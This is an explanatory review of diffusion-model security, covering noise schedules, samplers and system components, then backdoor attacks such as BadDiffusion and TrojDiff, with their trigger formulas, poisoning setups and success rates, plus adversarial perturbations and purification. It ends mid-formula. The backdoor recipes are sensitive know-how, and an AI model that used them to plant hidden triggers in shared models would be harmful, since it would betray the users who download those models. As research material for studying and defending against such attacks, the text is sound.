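# Security of Diffusion Models: Backdoors, Adversarial Perturbations and Purification

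## How diffusion models work and where an attacker can interfere

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to undo the gradual addition of random noise to data. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove noise step by step until an image appears. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney all turn written descriptions into pictures this way. Researchers have used the same method to fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small images, and generate speech and video. Because diffusion models are good at removing noise, engineers also put them in front of image classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) to clean up images that someone may have tampered with.

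Each of these uses gives somebody a reason to interfere. A vandal may want a popular image generator to produce something offensive on cue. A thief may want a tampered image to slip past the cleaning step. An illustrator may legitimately want to make a model fail when a stranger feeds it her drawings. To see how they could succeed, it helps to know which parts of a diffusion model are fixed, which parts it learns, and who supplies the rest.

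### Adding noise

Most later work builds on the version of the method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM) by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020). Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already proposed the general idea, inspired by thermodynamics, and Ho and colleagues showed that it could produce high-quality images.

The forward process involves no learning. It takes a clean image $x_0$ and, at each of $T$ timesteps, scales the pixel values slightly toward zero and adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). A fixed schedule of small numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ sets how much noise is added at each step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

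Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because sums of Gaussian noise are themselves Gaussian. Write $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of $\alpha_1$ up to $\alpha_t$. Then the noisy image at any timestep follows directly from the clean one:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much of the image is left. It starts near 1 and ends near 0.

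Take one pixel with brightness 204 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ho and colleagues rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, which turns 204 into 0.6. Suppose the random draw $\epsilon$ for this pixel comes out as −1. With their schedule, the same pixel at different timesteps looks like this:

| Timestep $t$ | $\bar\alpha_t$ | Weight on the image | Weight on the noise | Pixel value $x_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
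| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.247 |
| 250 | 0.524 | 0.724 | 0.690 | −0.256 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 0.280 | 0.960 | −0.792 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1.000 | −0.996 |

By the last step, the pixel's value almost exactly equals the noise, whatever its original brightness.

### Learning to take it away

The part that learns is the denoiser, a neural network written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. It receives a noisy image and the timestep, and it predicts the noise. Training repeats a short loop: pick a training image, pick a timestep at random, draw some noise, mix the two with the formula above, and adjust the network so that its prediction moves closer to the noise that went in. The loss is the mean squared error between the two:

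$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Ho and colleagues derived a more complicated loss from probability theory, with a different weight for each timestep, and found that dropping the weights gave better pictures. The simple version puts relatively less emphasis on images with very little noise, where the task is easy.

This loss compares the network's output for each noisy input with a target answer. It includes no separate check on what the picture should show, so whoever chooses the pairs of inputs and targets determines what the network learns. Several of the backdoor attacks on denoisers amount to adding the attacker's own pairs to the training set.

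A good guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean image, since the mixing formula runs backwards. With $\hat\epsilon$ standing for the denoiser's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, the estimate is

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,x_t \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\,\hat\epsilon.$$

The accuracy of the estimated clean pixel depends heavily on the timestep. Suppose the denoiser predicts noise of −0.9 for the pixel in the table when the true noise was −1. At step 100 this error gives an estimate of 0.566, close to the true value of 0.6. At step 500 the same error gives 0.26. Going from heavy noise to a finished image in one step would therefore be very inaccurate, so the reverse process takes many smaller steps.

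### Two ways to run the process in reverse

The rule that turns the denoiser's predictions into steps is the sampler. In DDPM sampling, the process starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats, from $t = T$ down to 1,

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \;-\; \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\;\hat\epsilon \;+\; \sigma_t z.$$

The middle term removes a small part of the predicted noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$ at every step except the final one, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much.

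This is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the cost of 50,000 images of just 32 by 32 pixels at about 20 hours on a single graphics card. Their alternative, DDIM, keeps the trained denoiser exactly as it is and changes only the sampler. Each step first estimates the clean image $\hat x_0$ and then moves to the next, lower noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t z.$$

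Song and colleagues write $\alpha_t$ for what Ho and colleagues write as $\bar\alpha_t$. One choice of $\sigma_t$ gives DDPM, and $\sigma_t = 0$ gives DDIM, which adds no fresh noise at any step. DDIM can also skip timesteps, and Song and colleagues generated good images with it 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM.

Under DDIM the final image is, in the words of *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026), "uniquely determined by the initial latent", meaning the starting noise. The starting noise is therefore an input in which an attacker can hide a trigger, as the BadDiffusion and TrojDiff attacks do. However, the sampler is separate from the denoiser, so the user can swap one sampler for another after downloading the model, and whatever the attacker planted must still work with the new sampler.

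### The parts of a text-to-image system

A diffusion model on its own generates random images similar to its training images. A system that generates what the user asks for has several more parts, often made by different people.

Training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of graphics-card time, much of it spent on detail that people cannot see. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation by first training an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a smaller array called a latent and a decoder turns the latent back into an image. Diffusion then happens entirely on the latents. The loss is the same as in pixel diffusion, with the latent $z_t$ in place of $x_t$. Stable Diffusion, the large public system built on this design, compresses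 a 512 by 512 pixel image to a 64 by 64 grid.

The other addition is a way for words to steer the denoiser. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. The denoiser reads them through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries $Q$ come from the noisy image, one for each location, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt. Each location compares its query with the key of every word and takes in a mixture of the values, weighted towards the words that match best, so the word "dog" influences the part of the image where the dog will be. The denoiser has no other access to the prompt, so an attacker who can change the text encoder's output can change the picture without modifying the denoiser.

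Stable Diffusion also uses classifier-free guidance. The denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and one without it, $\epsilon_{uc}$, and the sampler uses $\epsilon_{uc} + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{uc})$. A weight $w$ above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction.

Users can also adapt a diffusion model to a style or subject with a small add-on file called a LoRA. The method, introduced for language models in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 4 needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Users can quickly swap one LoRA file for another. They can also add $BA$ permanently into $W_0$, which leaves no separate add-on to inspect. A growing number of ready-made LoRA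 files are free to download from the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, according to *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025).

ControlNet lets a user guide the composition with a second image, such as a sketch, an outline or a human pose. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, freeze the weights of the original denoiser and make a trainable copy of its encoding half. The copy receives the guiding image, and its output feeds into the frozen network through layers whose weights start at zero. The system therefore behaves exactly like the original at the start of training, and the copy's influence grows as training continues. A user can check that the base model is intact, but that check does not cover the copy, which also shapes the image.

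### Backdoors, perturbations and purification

A backdoor is behavior hidden in a model during training that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern in the starting noise, a word in the prompt or a mark on an input image. Some papers call a backdoor a "Trojan". *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two training goals for the attacker. The model should produce the attacker's target when the trigger is present, and otherwise behave like the clean original so that nobody grows suspicious. On a classifier the target can only be a wrong label, but *BackdoorDM* lists five kinds of target for diffusion models: one fixed image, a patch stamped on every picture, an extra object, a substituted object and a change of style.

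An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model fail, even if the model itself is sound. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the example of a driving system that mistakes a stop sign for a slow sign. With a diffusion model, the perturbed input may be a prompt with a few changed characters or a photograph that someone wants to edit. People can also use perturbations to protect their pictures from being copied. For example, an artist can add one to her work before posting it, so that a model trained to imitate her style produces garbled images.

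Purification means adding noise to an image and then denoising it with a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. A perturbation of eight brightness levels is about 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. At timestep 100 in the table above, the added noise has a typical size of 0.32, about five times as large. The noise swamps the perturbation but leaves the broad shapes of the image, which the denoiser uses to rebuild a clean picture.

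Whether purification counts as a defense depends on who added the perturbation. A company that purifies images before classifying them is protecting itself. Someone who purifies an artist's protected drawings to train on them is attacking the artist, possibly with the same code. Truong and colleagues point out that when a security system relies on a diffusion model for purification, an attack on the model can disable the whole system.

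### What the attacker controls

Claims about attacks are hard to compare unless we know what each attacker was allowed to do, which can range from almost nothing to nearly everything.

At one extreme, the attacker supplies the whole model. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) assumes that the attacker controls the training and hands over the finished weights, and that the user runs ordinary DDPM or DDIM sampling without knowing that anything is wrong. This describes fairly well what happens when somebody downloads a model from a stranger's page on Hugging Face, where the user sees neither the training data nor the loss. *BadBlocks* (2025) treats this as the usual setting for backdoor attacks on diffusion models.

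An attacker may control only part of the system. In *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), the attacker can retrain one or more of the text encoders but has no access to the rest of the system or to the encoders' original training data. Once the model is in use, the attacker can only type the trigger into a prompt. The maker of a poisoned LoRA file would be in a similar position. Sometimes the attacker does not even need to enter the trigger. Truong and colleagues imagine a model that draws Starbucks products whenever a prompt contains the word "coffee", so innocent users would set off the backdoor.

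A still weaker attacker can alter only part of the training data. Large models learn from images gathered across the internet, where anyone can post. The developer picks the loss and the schedule and runs the training, so the altered examples have to work under settings the attacker did not choose. The key measure in this case is the poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, but the same rate can mean very different numbers of images. One percent is 500 images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with 50,000 small training images, and about 50 million in LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion. The poison rate matters much less for an attacker who runs the training, since nobody else checks how many examples they alter.

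Finally, an attacker may control only the input, which can be a prompt, an image or the starting noise. All adversarial perturbations are attacks of this kind. The attacker's knowledge then matters as much as their control. Truong and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has the weights and the code; gray-box attacks, where the attacker sees the finished images and the intermediate denoising steps; and black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only the finished images. Published models give everyone white-box access, including both the artist who computes a protective perturbation and the thief.

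### Reading the numbers

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how far generated images lie from real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, pass both sets of images through Inception, a network trained to recognize objects, and record the activity in one of its last layers. They summarize each set by the mean and the covariance of those features, $(m, C)$ for the generated images and $(m_w, C_w)$ for the real ones, and compute

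$$d^2 = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as images are blurred, swirled or otherwise damaged. It also depends on which real images are used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the same model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Backdoor studies usually report FID for images that a model generates without the trigger. A good score there means that the attack did not degrade the model's normal output, which is what the attacker wants, so it is not evidence that the model is clean.

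Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. When the target is one fixed image, researchers can measure the pixel difference between it and the output. When the target is a change in content, such as a cat where the prompt said dog, they need a judge. Lin and colleagues compare two, an image classifier and the language model GPT-4o, which answers yes-or-no questions about each picture. GPT-4o generally gave higher success rates for the same attacks. Lin and colleagues also measure how much of the rest of the prompt the image still follows, because drawing the cat and ignoring everything else reveals the attack.

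Defenses of classifiers are usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses a fixed group of attacks called AutoAttack. The default limit is 8/255, which allows every pixel value to move by up to eight brightness levels. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this limit is unrealistically generous to attackers, since simple detectors catch nearly all of the resulting images. This criticism is fair, but a more serious problem is that robust accuracy can overstate a defense's strength. It counts only the failures that a particular attack found, so further attacks can lower it but never raise it. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense.

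Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a correct answer is guaranteed by proof against every change up to a stated size. The standard method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calls the measured certified accuracy "approximate" because the votes are a sample and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Adding more noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy.

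The radius usually measures the overall (Euclidean) length of the change, whereas the 8/255 limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the two are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. A certificate covers only changes to the input. If someone tampered with the weights before the vote, the certificate still holds for the tampered model, but it does not cover a trigger larger than the radius.

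## Why the security of diffusion models was little studied at first

In March 2023, TrojDiff (Chen et al.) noted that people were using diffusion models to generate images, edit them and purify the inputs of classifiers, yet "there have been no existing works exploring their security". If that was right, engineers were relying on diffusion models to protect other systems without anyone having studied whether the diffusion models themselves were secure.

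### Testing the claim

The claim was not literally true. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, November 2022) showed how to hide a backdoor in the text encoder of a text-to-image system. A month later, *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, an attack that puts a backdoor in the denoiser itself.

Other kinds of security research had started even earlier. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites a membership inference attack on text-to-image models from October 2022. Such an attack tries to determine whether a particular picture was in the training data, which matters if the pictures are medical scans. The same month, Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. According to Truong and colleagues, the filter blocked sexual images but not violence or gore.

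Chen and colleagues may not have had a chance to read BadDiffusion before they wrote their own paper, since both appeared at CVPR in June 2023. The claim that the security of diffusion models was neglected is more accurate for autumn 2022 than for spring 2023, and more accurate for the denoiser than for the rest of the system.

Several candidates remain for the first backdoor attack on a diffusion model. Chou and colleagues call their study the first. They mention an earlier attack, apparently *Rickrolling the Artist*, that compromised only the text encoder, but they don't count it because the diffusion model itself stayed clean. Chen and colleagues also call TrojDiff the first. A fourth attack, BadT2I by Zhai and colleagues, followed later in 2023.

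| Date | Attack | Where the backdoor sits | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | A trigger in the prompt |
| December 2022 | BadDiffusion | Denoiser of a model without prompts | A trigger in the starting noise |
| March 2023 | TrojDiff | Denoiser of a model without prompts | A whole class of images as the target, and DDIM as well as DDPM |
| 2023 | BadT2I | Denoiser of a text-to-image model | Altered pairs of pictures and captions |

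Later papers disagree about which attack came first. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists BadDiffusion as the first attack on models without prompts and BadT2I as the first on models with them, and leaves out *Rickrolling the Artist*. *BadBlocks* puts TrojDiff first and describes *Rickrolling the Artist* as a later extension to text, although it came out four months before TrojDiff. For someone who types a prompt and gets the attacker's picture, the effect is the same whichever component was attacked. Judged by that effect, *Rickrolling the Artist* came first, and BadDiffusion was the first attack on the diffusion component.

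### Why attacks came late

Chen and colleagues noted the neglect but did not explain it, so any account of the reasons involves some inference. The simplest reason is that the models were new. DDPM dates from 2020, and the first backdoor attack on a diffusion model came about two and a half years later. The gap was longer for image classifiers. Deep neural networks took over image recognition in 2012, but the first backdoor attacks on them, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defenses. Backdoor research was also just getting started when diffusion models arrived. Very few defenses existed for any kind of model before 2020, and their number began to rise notably only in 2021.

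There was also little reason to worry about poisoned diffusion models until people were downloading them. Chou and colleagues imagine a victim who takes a ready-made model from an online repository because training one has become so expensive. Their example of a third-party model is Waifu Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that was fine-tuned (trained further on new images). Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022, and *Rickrolling the Artist* followed three months later. The timing suggests that this release did more to start the research than any technical discovery did.

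Security researchers had built their tools for classifiers. Lin and colleagues list three broad test suites for backdoor research, TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox, and all three are for image classification. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten possible outputs, so a defender can take each label in turn and search for a pattern that forces it. A diffusion model that generates images of the same size can produce any 32 by 32 color picture, and the number of such pictures has about 7,400 digits. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, call this kind of search nearly infeasible for diffusion models. They add that gradient-based methods, which trace an output back through the network to the input, work poorly on a process that can take thousands of denoising steps.

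Attacks on older image generators did not carry over easily to diffusion models. BAAAN, an attack from 2020, had already put backdoors into autoencoders and into GANs (generative adversarial networks), which turn a random input into an image in a single pass. An attacker can train those models directly to output a chosen picture whenever the input contains the trigger. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this method fails for diffusion models.

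One obstacle to planting a backdoor in a diffusion model is that the training loss measures the error of one noise prediction at a time, and no term in it links the finished picture to the starting noise. To make the model produce a chosen picture when the starting noise contains a trigger, the attacker therefore has to design a second forward process that turns that picture into noise containing the trigger, then derive the noise predictions that would reverse it. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff both do this, with different formulas.

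The second reason is that simply adding a trigger would push the starting noise outside its range, which Chen and colleagues treat as roughly −1 to 1. A white trigger pixel has the value 1, so adding noise of 0.8 gives 1.8. TrojDiff instead mixes the two, typically with weights of 0.4 for the trigger and 0.6 for the noise, which gives 0.88.

This second obstacle looks minor in hindsight. BadDiffusion adds the trigger to full-strength noise without rescaling, and the attack still works. About a third of ordinary Gaussian noise already falls outside that range. The missing link between input and output was the main difficulty. Getting around it took some mathematics, but two groups managed it within a few months of each other.

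Cost probably also held some researchers back, though less than one might think. Most university groups could not afford to train a system the size of Stable Diffusion from scratch, but small models took far less compute. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on Google's TPU hardware. An attacker needs even less compute, because fine-tuning a clean model is enough. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 training steps for this, an eighth of the number Ho and colleagues had used to train the original.

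Checking the results was slower. Chen and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each model to measure its normal quality. They tested six backdoored CIFAR-10 models with DDPM, and at the DDPM speed that Song and colleagues reported, generating the images would have taken one graphics card five days. That would have inconvenienced a small group, but it can hardly explain a delay of two and a half years.

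Chen and colleagues hint at a last reason. Security researchers had encountered diffusion models as a defense, in the form of purification, and people tend not to test a defense for the vulnerabilities it is meant to fix. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* presented an attack on diffusion models in that protective role in June 2024, fifteen months after the TrojDiff paper.

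### How the literature grew

By August 2024 there was enough work for Truong and colleagues to survey it. They compared their survey with six earlier ones of diffusion models, on subjects such as faster sampling, medical imaging and language, and found that none dealt with security. Theirs cites ten backdoor attacks, seventeen adversarial attacks and thirteen membership inference attacks. Defenses against backdoors were much scarcer, and its section on them discusses the methods of only three groups.

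Half a year later Lin and colleagues cited seven backdoor defenses for diffusion models. Their own benchmark included only a selection of published methods, with nine attacks and four defenses. In September 2025 Wei and colleagues compared their survey with three earlier ones on the security of diffusion models, whereas Truong and colleagues had found none thirteen months before. Wei and colleagues also widened the subject to copyright, fairness and false content. New defenses continued to appear in 2026, including *Backdoor Sentinel* in February and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* in September.

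These counts depend heavily on each survey's scope. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give the most carefully documented count in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*. They searched the main databases and conference proceedings and found 154 candidate papers, of which they kept 94 after reading titles and abstracts and 50 after reading the full texts. Ten of the 50 do not involve diffusion and serve only as comparisons. Most of the others use a diffusion model to carry out attacks, for example by making images that fool classifiers. Only four study attacks on a diffusion model, and all four concern models that write text. The survey deliberately excludes purification for image classifiers, so its 50 papers are a poor guide to how much work exists on attacking image generators.

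The watermark section of the general survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) likewise presents diffusion models as a tool that attackers use to strip ownership marks from images.

According to the surveys of diffusion security, defense lags behind attack. In 2024 Truong and colleagues called the whole field "still in its infancy". They found that nearly all the work concerned images and text, with almost none on audio, 3D models or time series. On the defense side, they found no method for reconstructing a trigger hidden in a text prompt, and none designed for a model with several triggers. In early 2025 Truong and Le still described backdoor defenses as "largely underexplored". Later that year, Wei and colleagues wrote that defenses tend to appear only in reaction to attacks, that most methods on either side lack theoretical backing, and that researchers had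 no standard tests for comparing them. They found almost no work on model extraction, where an attacker copies a private model by sending it many queries.

Researchers also studied a narrow range of models. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces at 64 by 64 pixels, and Chou and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and faces at 256 by 256. Text-to-image studies usually use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or the closely related 1.5, both from 2022. Wei and colleagues list six tests of defenses against backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety restrictions). Five used Stable Diffusion 1.4, including all three backdoor tests, and the sixth used version 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

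All of these models use a U-Net as the denoiser, a network built mainly from layers that process neighboring pixels together. Newer open systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 instead use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and process words and pieces of the image in one joint attention step. Some of the best-known methods would need a different version for a system without separate cross-attention layers. EvilEdit, an attack that *Backdoor Sentinel* describes, plants a backdoor by changing a few numbers in those layers, and the defense T2IShield looks for backdoors in the maps they produce.

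### Unstudied does not mean safe

A lack of published attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure. DDPM was vulnerable to backdoors from its publication in 2020, but nobody published one for two and a half years. Chou and colleagues then attacked the same basic design and found that altering 5% of the training data was enough, and that a few passes of fine-tuning could plant the backdoor in a clean model. Transformer-based systems and models that generate sound may likewise have few published attacks only because few people have tried.

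When there is little research on a topic, weaknesses in defenses can also go unnoticed. Truong and Le knew of only two earlier methods, Elijah and TERD, that try to reconstruct an unknown trigger from a suspect denoiser. Both did well with simple triggers, such as a white square, but often failed when the pattern was more complicated or the attacker had poisoned less of the data. Truong and Le were promoting a rival method, so they had reason to look for hard cases, but those tests were needed. Until someone ran them, the two methods looked more reliable than they were.

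The growing number of published attacks does not show how many models in circulation are compromised. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff are laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers controlled the training and knew the trigger. They prove that a stranger could upload a backdoored model that passes ordinary quality checks, but not how many models on Hugging Face contain a backdoor. Finding that out would take a detector that works when nobody knows the trigger, and the failures of Elijah and TERD suggest that no dependable one existed for denoisers before 2025.

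## Backdoors triggered by the starting noise

BadDiffusion and TrojDiff both train the denoiser to reverse the normal forward process and a second one that turns the attacker's picture into noise containing a trigger. They remove the trigger differently during the reverse process, which determines who can activate the backdoor.

### A second forward process

For TrojDiff, the attacker chooses a trigger $\delta$, which is an image such as Hello Kitty with pixel values from −1 to 1. The attacker also chooses a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much random noise stays in the mix. With $\mu = (1-\gamma)\delta$, the noisy version of the attacker's picture $x_0$ at timestep $t$ is

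$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\gamma\epsilon + \mu) + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0.$$

This is the usual forward process with $\gamma\epsilon + \mu$ in place of $\epsilon$. By the last timestep the original image has almost vanished, leaving a pale Hello Kitty under slightly weakened noise.

Take one pixel where the trigger is white ($\delta = 1$) and the attacker's picture is black ($x_0 = -1$). With $\gamma = 0.6$, $\mu$ is 0.4. At a timestep where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the weight on the picture is 0.5 and the weight on the noise is 0.866. If the random draw $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the altered process gives

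$$0.5\times(-1) + 0.866\times(0.6\times 0.5 + 0.4) \approx 0.106,$$

and the normal process would have given

$$0.5\times(-1) + 0.866\times 0.5 \approx -0.067.$$

In each training step, Chen and colleagues give the denoiser both normal and altered noisy images and train it to predict $\epsilon$ for all of them. The correct prediction for this pixel is therefore 0.5 in both cases. A value of 0.106 is ordinary, so nobody could tell from this pixel alone which process produced it. But the denoiser receives the whole image, and a faint Hello Kitty spread over thousands of values is easy to distinguish from pure noise.

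The attacker may not need new images. To make a CIFAR-10 model generate horses whenever the trigger is present, Chen and colleagues put the horse images already in the training set through both processes. They added outside images only when the target was something the model would not normally generate.

The formula above jumps straight to timestep $t$, but the reverse process goes one step at a time, so Chen and colleagues also needed a single-step version:

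$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\gamma\epsilon + k_t\,\mu.$$

Here $k_t$ sets how much of the trigger enters at step $t$. They found no simple formula for it, so they calculated the values one after another, starting from $k_1 = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_1}$, which is 0.01 with the usual schedule.

### Why TrojDiff needs its own sampler

The denoiser predicts only $\epsilon$, but the altered image also contains the trigger, and something has to remove it. The ordinary sampler does not. For the pixel above, a perfect prediction of 0.5 would lead it to estimate the clean value as

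$$\frac{0.106 - 0.866\times 0.5}{0.5} \approx -0.65,$$

which is dark gray instead of black. Subtracting $\gamma\epsilon + \mu = 0.7$ in place of 0.5 gives the correct value of −1.

Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a separate sampling rule for the attacker. For DDIM, it is the ordinary rule with the denoiser's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ replaced by $\gamma\hat\epsilon + \mu$. The DDPM version also shrinks the fresh noise by a factor of $\gamma$ and adds a correction that depends on $k_t$. Both versions contain the trigger.

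An attacker must therefore control both the sampling code and the starting noise to make a TrojDiff model produce its hidden picture. A user who downloads the model and runs standard code will never see the picture, so the backdoor is hard to discover by accident but also hard to use against anyone.

### What TrojDiff achieved

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of target. An in-domain target is a class of image that the model can already generate. They used horses for CIFAR-10 and smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. An out-of-domain target is a class outside the model's original training data, for which they used handwritten eights. The third was a single fixed image, Mickey Mouse. The trigger was either a Hello Kitty image blended into the noise or a white square in the bottom right corner, a tenth of the image's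 size.

These are the results for the two class targets with DDPM sampling. The FID columns refer to images generated without the trigger.

| Training images | Target | Success, Hello Kitty | Success, white square | Average FID, backdoored | FID, clean fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Horses | 90.1% | 79.3% | 4.72 | 4.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten eights | 99.3% | 99.8% | 4.80 | 4.60 |
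| CelebA | Smiling faces with makeup | 96.9% | 92.4% | 5.65 | 5.88 |
| CelebA | Handwritten eights | 99.2% | 99.7% | 5.55 | 5.88 |

When the target was a picture of Mickey Mouse, the CIFAR-10 models reproduced it almost exactly, with a mean squared error of about 0.00001. DDIM gave similar results. Average success for the handwritten eights stayed above 98% on both datasets, and the lowest single result was 97.6%.

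The 96.9% for faces is the best in-domain result, but it depends on an imperfect classifier, which labeled each generated face as belonging to the target class or not. The classifier was only 80% accurate on CelebA overall and accepted only 89.6% of real photographs from the target class. The generated faces scored higher than the real ones, probably because they were more typical of what the classifier had learned to recognize.

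The FID results mostly favor the attacker. On CIFAR-10 with DDPM, the backdoor raised the average FID by at most 0.20 compared with a clean model given the same amount of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on clean data alone raised the FID from 3.18, the score of the original model that Chen and colleagues downloaded, to 4.60. A careful user might notice that the model is worse than the original, but could not tell whether a backdoor or ordinary fine-tuning was the cause.

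The backdoor takes many training steps to form. In Chen and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 with horses as the target, the success rate under DDIM was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000, and it leveled off at around 100,000 steps. The quality of normal images hardly changed throughout, so a user monitoring it would see no sign of the backdoor.

The amount of randomness in the trigger also affects the attack. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the triggered noise is so similar to ordinary noise that the denoiser fails to distinguish them, and the success rate falls to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM. With $\gamma = 0.3$, traces of Hello Kitty appear in the generated images.

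For the white square, Chen and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$ inside the square and left the rest of the noise unchanged. With $\gamma = 0$, a purely white square, the finished pictures had a gray patch in the corner, and on CIFAR-10 the share of generated eights that resembled real ones fell from 75% to 40%.

Chen and colleagues explain that the denoiser cannot turn fixed pixels into varied outputs. The sampling rule makes it possible to say exactly where the gray comes from. If $\gamma = 0$, the rule multiplies the denoiser's prediction by zero, so nothing the denoiser has learned can affect those pixels. The starting value is $\mu = 1$, and the first estimate of the clean pixel is

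$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}} \approx 0.003,$$

almost exactly the middle of the scale from −1 to 1, which is gray. Every later step gives the same estimate. Even a little noise in the square restores the denoiser's influence.

### BadDiffusion changes the denoiser's answer

Chou and colleagues took the other route and trained the denoiser to remove the trigger itself. Their altered forward process is

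$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x'_0$ is the attacker's picture and $r$ is an ordinary training image with the trigger pasted over part of it, such as a stop sign or a pair of glasses. The noise keeps its full strength, and its average moves toward $r$ as the attacker's picture fades. Because the image underneath changes from one example to the next while the trigger stays the same, the denoiser learns to respond to the trigger alone.

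For altered examples the loss becomes

$$\left\lVert\, \epsilon + \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\beta_t}\,r \;-\; \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t) \right\rVert^2,$$

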